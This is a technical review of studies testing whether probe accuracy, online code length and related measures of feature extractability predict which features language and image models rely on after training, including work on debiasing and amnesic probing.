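One study probed 25 language models for seven linguistic features, such as tense and the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree. Probing all twelve layers of a model for each feature gave 84 accuracies per model. The study then fine-tuned every model on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and used linear regression to predict the models' scores on those tasks from their probing accuracies. As a baseline, it ran the same regression with random numbers in place of the accuracies.

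With three well-chosen probing accuracies, the prediction error was 42% to 81% smaller than the baseline's, depending on the task. With all twelve layers of a single probing feature, the average reduction was between 38% and 43%. No probing feature was best for every task. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence entails another, the accuracies for the subject's number (singular or plural) made the prediction 20% worse than random numbers did. The layers with the highest accuracies were not necessarily the best predictors. A layer helps the regression if its accuracy rises and falls with the models' scores, so a layer where the probe is nearly perfect on every model can't help.

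The figure for three accuracies is probably too optimistic. There are 95,284 ways to choose three accuracies out of 84, and with only 25 models to fit, some of these choices will predict well by luck. Zhu and colleagues used cross-validation, but this doesn't remove the bias if they also used the cross-validated error to choose the combination.

Moreover, the researchers made 20 of the 25 models by training copies of four others on scrambled text to damage them. A damaged model will tend to do worse on both probes and tasks, so the regression may largely measure the damage. Testing how well the method ranks the five intact models would be more informative, but five is too few for a regression.

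A model can score well on GLUE by using a spurious feature, because GLUE's test examples come from the same sources as its training examples. Even a perfect prediction of the model's score would therefore not show whether it relies on a given feature. Zhu and colleagues also compare different models on one task, whereas predicting reliance requires comparing different features in one model. Their results support the claim that frozen probes provide some information about how well a model will perform after fine-tuning.

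### The age of the tested models

The pre-trained language models in all three studies date from 2018 to 2020. BERT came out in 2018, and GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 in 2019, so the central result about extractability and reliance comes from models about seven or eight years old. The GloVe vectors are from 2014. No published experiment seems to have measured how extractable two competing features are in a language model from 2025 or 2026 and then checked which one the model relies on after fine-tuning.

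The components of such an experiment already exist in separate studies. The recent tests of LLaMA and Qwen models on HANS measured reliance on word overlap, but not how easily the models could extract overlap and sentence structure beforehand. The work on excess description length measured how much information Llama and Qwen models gain from fine-tuning, but on tasks without a planted competing feature.

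It is hard to guess how the result would apply to larger models. A larger model may learn both features from a handful of examples, so both code lengths would be close to their minimum and the ratio would mostly reflect noise. Developers also often fine-tune large models by training a small set of added weights while leaving the rest unchanged. This limits how much the representations can change, so a frozen probe might predict the outcome better than it would for BERT. Researchers could test both guesses with Lovering and colleagues' templates, since the sentences and the code that generates them are public.

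## Tests on images and synthetic tasks

The experiments on language models did not compare a frozen probe's accuracy with later reliance on a feature. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) came close to doing so with image networks in *What shapes feature representations?*. Their networks started from random weights, so the representations they probed before training were untrained.

### Accuracy before training

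Hermann and Lampinen generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They applied linear probes to the upper layers of two untrained image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. The researchers then trained the networks on images in which two features always went together, so either one was enough to predict the label. In both trained networks, colour was easier to read than shape when those two were paired, and shape was easier to read than texture.

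This result is only weak evidence that probe accuracy predicts reliance, because it covers just two pairs of features and the outcome was another probe accuracy rather than the network's behaviour. It still supports the earlier argument against subtracting an untrained network's score when forecasting reliance, since that score was the predictor here.

A second experiment did test behaviour, using strings of 32 bits as inputs. One half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other half carried a hard one, which depends on whether two bits differ. A feature's *predictivity* is the share of examples in which it matches the label. The hard feature's predictivity was 90%, and the easy feature's ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the condition. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on 256 examples, then measured its reliance on each feature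 with test inputs in which the other feature no longer predicted the label.

In one condition, the easy feature had a predictivity of 65%. Before training, a probe on the last hidden layer decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard feature at chance (50%). The network learned the easy feature first, as these accuracies suggest. When it began to learn the hard feature, both its use of the easy feature and the probe's accuracy on that feature fell, though not to chance. By the end of training, the network relied more on the hard feature.

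When the easy feature predicted 80% of the labels, the network instead relied more on that feature, even though the hard one predicted 90%. Across the conditions, the hard feature became less readable from the trained network as the easy one became more predictive. Even a nonlinear probe trained on 2,048 examples recovered little more of it.

The initial probe accuracies should be about the same in all these conditions, because the network's starting weights don't depend on how the features relate to the label. They could therefore indicate which feature the network would learn first, but predicting which one it would rely on at the end also requires knowing how well each feature predicts the label.

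The images gave a similar result. When one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched the label in at most 90% of images, the first feature never became less readable during training. The second mostly stayed as readable as before or became less readable.

### Varying predictivity and ease separately

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, set both properties by hand. They call ease of extraction *availability*, and they built it into their data instead of measuring it with a probe. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the spurious feature and $z_t$ for the target. (Neither feature determines the label here, so the target is simply the more reliable one.) They generate an example in three steps:

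1. Pick the label, with both values equally likely.
2. Draw $z_s$ and $z_t$ from normal distributions with means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_t$ and variance 1. In the main experiments, the correlation between them within each class is 0.6.
3. Multiply each number by its own *amplification*, $\alpha_s$ or $\alpha_t$, place it along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and add the two vectors:

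$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_t z_t w_t .$$

The best guess from one feature alone is the sign of its number, so its predictivity is

$$\rho_i = \tfrac12\left[1+\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\mu_i/\sqrt2\right)\right].$$

A mean of 1.28 gives 90% and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%. The formula does not include amplification, so the researchers can make a feature larger in the input without making it more informative. In other experiments, they made the target harder to extract by passing it through layers of a random network.

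Some use of the spurious feature is justified, because it carries information about the label. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, for example, the best classifier gives the target about 2.5 times as much weight as the spurious feature, but not all the weight. Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the spurious feature minus the reliance of the best classifier. They measure reliance on a grid of 900 test points:

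$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{t,i})\Big|\right).$$

If $\hat y_i$ is 1 for a positive prediction and 0 for a negative one, reliance is $1$ for a network that uses only the spurious feature, $-1$ for one that uses only the target, and 0 for one that uses both equally.

When the two features were equally predictive, eight-layer networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the spurious feature even when it was less predictive. The experiment changed only the amplification, not the information in the features, so the results support the causal claim that Lovering and colleagues could not make.

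Probe accuracy on these inputs could not have predicted the result. A weighted sum of the entries of $x$ recovers each number exactly, whatever its amplification, so a fully trained linear probe would be near 100% accurate on both. The number of training steps a probe needs would have shown the difference, because by the gradient descent formula given earlier, an amplification 64 times as large makes learning about 4,100 times as fast.

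Still, speed doesn't fully explain the bias. Linear networks also learn the amplified feature first, but Hermann and colleagues found that they ended training with relatively little bias. Replacing the linear activations with ReLU or tanh increased the bias on the same data, and so did adding layers to a ReLU network.

The same pattern appeared in pictures of a circle and a square, in which each shape's colour carried one feature. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, an image network (ResNet-18) was biased towards the circle's colour even when the square's colour was more predictive.

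Availability is harder to define for photographs. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the network was more sensitive to the background than the best classifier would be. Hermann and colleagues infer that the background is more available than the bird. Using that availability to predict reliance would be circular, because they inferred it from reliance. A better test is to alter the images and see whether reliance changes. When they enlarged the bird, blanked out parts of the background or removed the background's colour, networks classified more birds correctly on conflicting backgrounds.

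### The neural tangent kernel

The *neural tangent kernel* is a matrix whose entries measure how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of outputs across the training set. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the error along that pattern shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the training time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

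Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to explain why only nonlinear networks were strongly biased. They calculated how much the learned function changes when one feature's amplification changes slightly. In a linear network, both features have the same effect regardless of their amplification. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the more amplified feature has the larger effect if its product $\alpha\mu$ is also larger. To meet this condition, a spurious feature with 70% predictivity would need about 2.4 times the amplification of a target with 90%. This is at most a rough guide, because the proof assumes very little variance within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Even with these simplifications, the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative.

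Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of small variance, since examples in real datasets are widely scattered. They analyse a linear network on data that form clusters, most of which contain examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label. If the clusters' centres are at right angles to each other, their formula implies that the network's output at the centre of cluster $k$, measured towards the correct label, is

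$$\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}{S+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $S$ is the average variance in each direction. An output of 1 would be exactly right.

For example, suppose two large clusters hold 45% of the data each, two small clusters of counterexamples hold 5% each, and all the centres have a squared length of 4. With a variance of 1, the output is 0.64 for the large clusters but 0.17 for the small ones. With a variance of 0.01, the outputs are 0.99 for the large clusters and 0.95 for the small ones, so the imbalance hardly matters.

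This does not necessarily contradict the claim that linear networks are unbiased, because the two papers measure different things. Lim and colleagues derive the best linear fit under squared error, while Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that of the best classifier as bias. Much of what Lim and colleagues call shortcut learning would therefore not count as bias under Hermann and colleagues' definition.

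Lim and colleagues also propose a measure of availability for real datasets. A feature assigns each training input a label of $+1$ or $-1$, and $g$ is the vector of these labels. With $K$ for the kernel,

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}
=\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}}\left\langle v_i,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right\rangle^2 ,$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Availability is high when the feature's labels line up with eigenvectors $v_i$ that have large eigenvalues. In effect, it estimates how quickly the network would learn the feature, without training a probe.

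In a set of handwritten digits where some images had a patch in the corner, the patch's availability rose with its size. With a pre-trained ResNet-18, availability was also higher for spurious labels than for true ones on Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. But the gaps after 1,000 updates were small, about 0.015 on Waterbirds and 0.020 on CelebA. For Waterbirds, the reported spread over five runs is about three times the gap.

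In the tests on photographs, Lim and colleagues chose the spurious labels by looking at what the trained network predicted for each group of test images, so these tests were not forecasts either. On Waterbirds, the spurious label was "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. The network's predictions matched this label 83% of the time and the true label 82% of the time, so the network's reliance on the spurious label was not much clearer than the gap in availability.

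A dataset of dogs and cats gave stronger evidence. Most of the cats in the training images were dark and most of the dogs were bright. The test compared two networks that differed only in their starting weights. In a ResNet-18 with random initial weights, the spurious label (brightness) was more available by this measure than the true label (species), and the network relied more on brightness. In the network pre-trained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, species was more available and the network relied more on it.

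Availability by this definition varies with predictivity. When Lim and colleagues strengthened the correlation between the spurious and true labels, the spurious label's availability rose. This may help in predicting reliance, which depends on both properties, but it makes the measure less suitable for separating their effects.

The measure also failed when the data contained more than one shortcut. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from random weights. Its test predictions were closer to the background labels than to the true labels, but the background labels had lower availability throughout. The network had first learned to predict "landbird" for every image, which was right for most of the training set. The true labels were closer to this constant prediction than the background labels were, which raised their availability. Balancing the classes,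 or removing the constant pattern before computing the score, might fix this failure but would not help with two shortcuts that both vary from image to image.

### Predicting when a network switches features

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses code length to forecast the dataset size at which a network switches from one feature to another. The total cost of using feature $f$ on $N$ examples is

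$$C_f(N)=L_f+N\,\ell_f .$$

The fixed cost $L_f$ is the model part of the online code for a predictor based on $f$, and $\ell_f$ is that predictor's loss per label once it has learned. A simple spurious feature has a low fixed cost and a high loss, so it is cheaper on small datasets. The target becomes cheaper when

$$N > \frac{L_t-L_s}{\ell_s-\ell_t}.$$

In the running example, the model part of the code was 92 bits for feature A and 335 bits for feature B, and the final losses were 0.12 and 0.02. If those losses were for predicting the task's labels, the switch would come at $243/0.10 = 2{,}430$ examples, the dataset size at which B's online code became shorter than A's.

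To calculate the costs from data, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. For each feature, make a version of the dataset in which all the other features are shuffled, so that a network can learn only from that one.
2. Compute the online code length on this data and take its model part as the fixed cost.
3. Measure the trained predictor's loss on held-out examples from the original dataset.
4. Repeat the last two steps for partly trained predictors, which have a lower fixed cost and a higher loss.
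5. Find the cheapest predictor at every dataset size, and note where it changes from one feature to the other.

The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In the first scenario, the digit's shape always predicted the label correctly, and its colour did so 75% of the time. The best predictor based on colour has a loss of 0.81 bits per label, so switching to shape saves up to that much on every example. The next table shows what this implies if shape takes 1,000 more bits to learn than colour, which is an invented figure.

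| Examples with the wrong colour | Bits saved per example | Examples at the switch | Of which wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 | 1,230 | 310 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2,130 | 210 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12,400 | 120 |

When counterexamples are rare, the network needs a much larger dataset but fewer counterexamples in total. A colour that is rarely wrong justifies more confident predictions, so each mistake adds more bits to the loss.

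The second scenario made the spurious feature harder to learn than the target. The researchers added noise so that the shape was right only 85% of the time. They also put a pattern of 32 pixels at the edge of each image. Each pattern came from one of two sets of 50, and the set showed whether red meant a high or a low digit in that image. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with the colour and get every label right. More data should make the network less reliable on new kinds of images, because memorising the patterns becomes worthwhile only when the dataset is large enough. As expected, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the patterns at large ones.

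To find the actual switch, the researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on datasets of many sizes and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images. The switch is the dataset size at which shuffling the second feature starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the first. Across all settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The plotted sizes are also close to equal, which the correlation alone doesn't guarantee, because it could be this high even if every prediction were too large by the same factor. As predicted, the switch happened at smaller dataset sizes when the colours were noisier and at larger ones when there were more patterns.

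The forecast is less accurate about how the switch happens. It is based on the assumption that a network uses one feature or the other, so it predicts a sudden change, but real networks changed gradually and used both features for a while.

It also takes a lot of compute, because every point on a learning curve requires training networks from scratch. This is why the researchers used only small networks and simple images. For a single task, testing the trained network directly would again take less compute. Shuffling every feature but one is easy with coloured digits but would be very difficult with sentences.

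Treating the fixed part of an online code as a description of the network is only a heuristic. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* points out that every bit of the code encodes a label and none encodes the network's weights. The paper proves that the length of the fixed part is, on average, an upper bound on the length of such a description when the network fits nearly all its training labels. A predictor that uses only colour and gets a quarter of the labels wrong doesn't meet this condition. The close agreement between predicted and observed sizes therefore supports the method better than the theory does.

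### Which rule a sequence model follows

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, used code length to compare whole rules instead of features. They trained networks that turn one sequence into another on very few examples, sometimes just one, so that several rules fitted the training data perfectly. If the only example pairs an input of 40 a's with an output of 40 b's, the network could learn to count the a's and write that many b's, or to write 40 b's whatever the input.

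They measured behaviour as the share of 100 random seeds for which the network followed a rule without error on new inputs. To get a rule's online code length, they sent the original training examples as the first block and then new examples labelled by the rule. The table shows some of their results, with the share of seeds first and the code length in nats second.

| Training data | Network | First rule | Second rule |
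|---|---|---|---|
| One string of 40 letters | LSTM without attention | Count: 100%, 0.01 | Fixed output: 0%, 97.5 |
| One string of 10 letters | LSTM without attention | Count: 0%, 88.3 | Fixed output: 0%, 48.7 |
| Four nested strings | Transformer | Middle symbol: 69%, 4.8 | Fixed position: 0%, 35.0 |
| Four nested strings | Convolutional | Middle symbol: 0%, 202.6 | Fixed position: 100%, 0.0 |
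| 40 symbols, 36 of them also with "thrice" | Convolutional | Repeat three times: 75%, 1.4 | Ignore "thrice": 0%, 49.9 |
| 40 symbols, 6 of them also with "thrice" | Convolutional | Repeat three times: 0%, 131.6 | Ignore "thrice": 0%, 29.7 |

In all four main tasks, whenever some seeds followed a rule perfectly, the rule that the most seeds followed also had the shortest code. Code length also ranked the rules when no seed followed either one, as in the second and last rows. That ranking is harder to interpret, because a network may follow neither rule even when one has a shorter code than the other.

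Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the Bayesian argument that a ratio of evidence predicts reliance, with the difference in code length as an estimate of the log odds. But code length and reliance agree partly because of how code length is computed. The first new example is encoded by a network trained only on the ambiguous data, so its code length directly measures what that network does. Kharitonov and Chaabouni acknowledge that sending all the new examples in one block would make the code length equal to the trained network's loss on them. Code length is therefore a more sensitive measure of reliance here, rather than a prediction made before training.

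The preferences were fairly stable. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the networks' size and other settings, the preferred rule changed in only 3 of 136 cases. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was important in the task with nested strings, where networks trained with little dropout shifted towards the fixed-position rule. A code length measured with one dropout rate may therefore not predict what the same architecture does with another.

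## When a readable feature is not used, and the reverse

In the fine-tuning experiments, language models usually relied more on features that were easier to extract. Other studies have found features that a probe can read but the model hardly uses, and in a few cases a model relied on a feature that a probe could barely read beforehand. These mismatches have different causes, and they aren't all evidence against the same measures.

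### Learning a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested separately whether a model can learn a feature and whether it prefers that feature to another. They pre-trained twelve RoBERTa models on text from Wikipedia and books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

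They paired four linguistic features with five surface features, which gave 20 tasks. The linguistic features include having a main verb that ends in "-ing" and having an irregular past verb. The surface features include containing the word "the", being longer than a certain number of words, and being in title case. In training, every sentence had both features of its pair or neither. In testing, every sentence had exactly one of them and came from a new template. Half of the test sentences were target-only, a type that Lovering and colleagues left out of their English experiments.

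The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. When errors are equally common in both classes, it equals twice the accuracy minus one.

Warstadt and colleagues used nine control tasks, one per feature, to check whether each model could learn the feature when nothing competed with it. Most models scored close to the maximum, even after little pre-training. But models pre-trained on less than 100 million words did badly on two tasks, detecting adjectives and detecting a construction found in "Sue is eager to sleep" but not in "Sue is likely to sleep". The researchers left out results from models that scored below 0.7 (about 85% accuracy) on the relevant control.

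The models that passed the controls still mostly followed the surface features. Only the public model followed the linguistic feature with any regularity, and even that model often followed the surface feature. The researchers then replaced a small share of the training set with sentences that had only one of the two features.

| Words of pre-training | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic feature took over |
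|---|---|
| 1 million | not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (public model) | partly at 0% |

The 100-million-word models and the public model behave differently when two features compete, but the control scores could not have predicted this because both kinds of model learn nearly all the features in isolation. Probe accuracies near the ceiling have the same problem, although the controls involved fine-tuning the whole network rather than training a probe on a frozen one.

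Description length and learning speed might predict reliance better than accuracy does, because a feature can become quicker to learn after its accuracy has stopped rising. Nobody seems to have measured either for these feature pairs. The closest data are Zhang and colleagues' code lengths for similar RoBERTa models. On most tasks, these hardly fell after 100 million words of pre-training, whereas the preference for linguistic features kept growing up to 30 billion. If the features in the 20 tasks follow the same pattern, the target's code length alone would not predict the growing preference. Relative extractability could still predict it if surface features become harder to read with more pre-training.

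The preference also varied a lot between surface features. Most models ignored sentence length even without conflicting examples, but they strongly preferred title case. When title case competed with irregular past verbs, the public model needed 10 conflicting sentences in 10,000 to switch, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. This fits the idea that the outcome depends on both features. But the comparison with the public model is harder to interpret than the others, because its training text also included news and web pages, and there is only one such model.

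### Debiased models that make the shortcut easier to read

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, probed models after training meant to stop them from relying on a shortcut. They fine-tuned BERT on the inference datasets MNLI and SNLI, and on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a text supports a claim. The shortcuts were overlap between the words of the premise and hypothesis, the hypothesis's words appearing in the same order in the premise, and negative words such as "nobody".

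All the debiasing methods use a weak model that learns the shortcut. *Debiased focal loss* multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With $\gamma=2$, an example with $p_b=0.9$ has a weight of 0.01, and one with $p_b=0.3$ has a weight of 0.49. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails. *Product of experts* instead multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and uses only the main model afterwards.

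The next table shows results on MNLI. Compression is computed from the online code of a linear probe that detects the shortcut, with balanced labels. The HANS columns give accuracy on pairs that have the shortcut but no entailment, so higher values mean less reliance on the shortcut. The weak model in the last two rows is a very small BERT.

| Model | Compression, word overlap | HANS, word overlap, % | Compression, same order | HANS, same order, % |
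|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BERT | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pre-trained BERT | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, weak model trained first | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Focal loss, both models trained together | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

The model in the last row relies least on a shared word order and has the most readable representation of it. All eight debiased models on MNLI had higher compression than the ordinary model for both shortcuts, and all did better on HANS. Probe accuracy also rose, but by less, from 88.8% to 93.0% for word overlap in the last row. Learning speed and Bayesian evidence would probably rise too, since they describe much the same loss-data curve.

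On SNLI, however, two of the seven debiased models had lower compression for word overlap than the ordinary model, yet did better on HANS. The evidence that more successful debiasing goes with more readable shortcuts is also weaker than the evidence that debiasing raises compression. Across the debiased models, robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven comparisons, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The correlation was −0.26 for negative words on MNLI, where some models became no more robust but still had higher compression. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and all seven 95% intervals include zero when calculated with Fisher's transformation, as for Lovering and colleagues' correlations above.

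A better-controlled experiment changed only $\gamma$. Increasing it from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, made the shortcuts on MNLI steadily easier to read. The change seems fairly specific to the shortcuts, because the debiased models' average compression on nine linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, was close to that of the ordinary model.

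The mathematics of product of experts suggests one possible reason. If the combined prediction ends up matching the true probabilities $p(y\mid x)$, the main model's own prediction must be

$$p_m(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_b(y\mid x)} .$$

The main model has to correct for the weak model's prediction, which generally requires detecting the shortcut. It can ignore the shortcut only in special cases, such as when the shortcut and the other features are independent once the label is known. Word overlap and sentence structure are probably not independent in this way.

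### Gender bias and the output layer

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, also used the online code but found that compression could be a good indicator of biased behaviour. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict a person's occupation from a biography and, separately, to identify which words refer to the same person. The test for the second task compares sentences that fit gender stereotypes about jobs with sentences that contradict them.

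The debiasing methods all change the training data. Scrubbing removes names and words such as "she" and "husband". Subsampling and oversampling balance the number of men and women in each occupation. Anonymization removes names of people and other entities, and counterfactual augmentation adds copies of sentences with male entities replaced by female ones.

After fine-tuning, they froze the representations and retrained the output layer on the original, biased data. They measured bias in the occupation task as the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the model's accuracy gap between women and men. In the second task, they measured it as the difference in F1 between the two kinds of sentence.

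| Task and training data | Compression of gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Occupation, oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Occupation, subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Occupation, scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Reference, original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Reference, anonymized | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Reference, counterfactual | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
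| Reference, both | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

In the reference task, compression accounts for 82% of the variance in bias across training runs. This is not a very demanding test, because the runs form two groups. Compression and bias are both low in the runs with counterfactual data and both high in the rest.

In the occupation task, compression accounted for only 5% of the variance in the bias measure shown. Subsampling more than halved the bias but hardly changed the compression, and retraining the output layer brought most of the bias back. After retraining, compression accounted for 30% of the variance, and its relationship with bias was stronger for all but one of the bias measures in this task. Compression therefore predicted the bias of a retrained output layer better than that of the existing one.

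Orgad and colleagues also trained an output layer on top of a frozen RoBERTa. Subsampling reduced the bias here too, even though the representations could not change. Two models can therefore have identical scores on all four measures but differ in how much they rely on gender. The difference comes entirely from the output layer, which probes do not measure.

This helps explain how both studies can be right. Mendelson and Belinkov changed the loss but left the shortcut in the training data, so their models had to learn when not to rely on it. Scrubbing removes many of the signs of gender from the training data, and counterfactual augmentation makes gender less useful for the task. With either change, training does less to make the model represent gender. Oversampling leaves the gender words in place, and it produced the same pattern Mendelson and Belinkov found, as compression doubled while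 bias fell slightly.

Orgad and colleagues do not explain why the studies differ, but they suggest that social biases may behave differently from quirks of a dataset. One could test the role of the output layer by retraining it on ordinary data in Mendelson and Belinkov's debiased models. If the models then relied on the shortcut again, the debiasing would have mostly changed how they used it, not what their representations contained.

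### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The compression values for the debiased models all come from probes applied after fine-tuning, so they are not forecasts. If someone had used Mendelson and Belinkov's scores to predict which models rely on the shortcut, assuming that more readable features get used more, they would usually have ranked the models in the wrong order.

Probing scores can change a great deal during fine-tuning. Both papers also probed the pre-trained models, which allows a direct comparison of scores before and after. The table covers ordinary fine-tuning, without debiasing.

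| Feature | Model and task | Compression before | Compression after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | BERT, MNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Tense of the main verb | BERT, MNLI | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| Negative word in the claim | BERT, FEVER | 1.64 | 2.97 |
| Gender of the person in a biography | RoBERTa, occupation | 10.12 | 4.12 |
| Stereotypical gender of a job | RoBERTa, reference | 0.96 | 1.98 |

Before fine-tuning on MNLI, tense has higher compression than word overlap, but afterwards the order reverses. This comparison is rough because the two features come from different probing datasets. The changes within each row are safer to interpret. All the shortcuts for inference and fact-checking became much easier to read.

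In the last row, a feature influenced the model's behaviour although a probe could not read it in advance. The pre-trained code for a job's stereotypical gender is slightly longer than the uniform code, so anyone forecasting from it would have judged the feature unreadable. After fine-tuning, compression doubled and the model did clearly better on stereotypical sentences. The probe had to generalise to jobs it had not seen, a hard test that probably lowered the score before fine-tuning.

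Word overlap is a milder case. A linear probe on BERT's summary vector for the sentence pair detected overlap with only 77.4% accuracy when BERT was pre-trained and 59.7% when it was untrained. The earlier guess that overlap is easy to detect in an untrained network was wrong, at least for a linear probe on this one vector. A probe that compared the vectors of individual words might do much better. Scores from a frozen network can evidently underestimate features that fine-tuning will gather into one vector, which is a reason to prefer the unfrozen classifiers of Lovering and colleagues for predicting what the network will rely on.

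Fine-tuning can also make a feature harder to read. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measured gender compression in every layer of BERT and RoBERTa models before and after fine-tuning on occupations. Compression fell sharply in all the models, especially in the last layers, and often ended below its value in a randomly initialised network fine-tuned on the same task. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the remaining bias comes from the output layer, which agrees with Orgad and colleagues' retraining results.

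Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also debiased models without fine-tuning them on a task. In BERT-large, adding counterfactual data during pre-training cut the final layer's compression from 23.08 to 11.98, but adding the data after pre-training cut compression only to 20.34. In BERT-base, extra training with more dropout raised compression from 23.47 to 24.63, while the model's score on a test of stereotyped output moved slightly towards neutral. So the mismatch between representation and behaviour that Mendelson and Belinkov found for dataset shortcuts can also occur with gender.

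### Features that the task doesn't need

A representation can contain a feature simply because nothing in training removed it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training natural language inference models on data in which the feature never varied. They selected MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, leaving 69,652 training pairs, so tense could not help predict the label. They made similar sets with only singular subjects or only singular objects.

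They trained LSTMs and simpler models that sum word vectors, then froze them and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units. The comparison models were trained on the same amount of ordinary MNLI data. The table shows the probe's accuracy on LSTMs that average their activations over the sentence, where chance is 50%.

| Feature | Ordinary data, % | Data in which the feature never varies, % |
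|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The pre-trained word vectors explain a large part of the probe's scores. In models trained on all of MNLI, starting from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%, and for subject number from 76.5% to 67.7%. Memorised vocabulary doesn't explain the scores, since the key words in the probe's test set did not occur in its training set. In synthetic tests, the models encoded even features that varied at random with respect to the label.

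The selection used automatic grammatical labels, which agreed with the original probing labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so a few sentences in the past-tense set were probably in the present. This flaw seems too small to explain the nearly identical accuracies. But when tense never varies in training, nothing pushes the model to discard information about it. The result therefore mainly shows that a readable feature may be left over from pre-training, not that models actively encode useless features.

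This problem affects accuracy, description length, learning speed and Bayesian evidence equally. Each is computed from the representations and the feature's own labels, so none depends on whether the feature helps with the task. Relative extractability has the same problem unless the researcher already knows that both features fit the training labels.

### Removing a feature and observing the output

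Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by deleting a feature from BERT's representations and checking whether its word predictions changed. They deleted the feature by *iterative null-space projection*:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights $W$ to predict the feature from the vectors $h$.
2. Project the vectors with a matrix $P$ such that $WPh = 0$, which removes every direction the classifier used.
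3. Repeat with new classifiers until one does no more than a point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the projected vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.

Removing any of the 768 directions can do damage, whatever they encode, so the control removes the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. It could see the words in this experiment, so its task was mostly to reproduce them.

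| Feature | Probe accuracy, % | Most common label, % | Directions removed | Word accuracy, feature removed, % | Word accuracy, random removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
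| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

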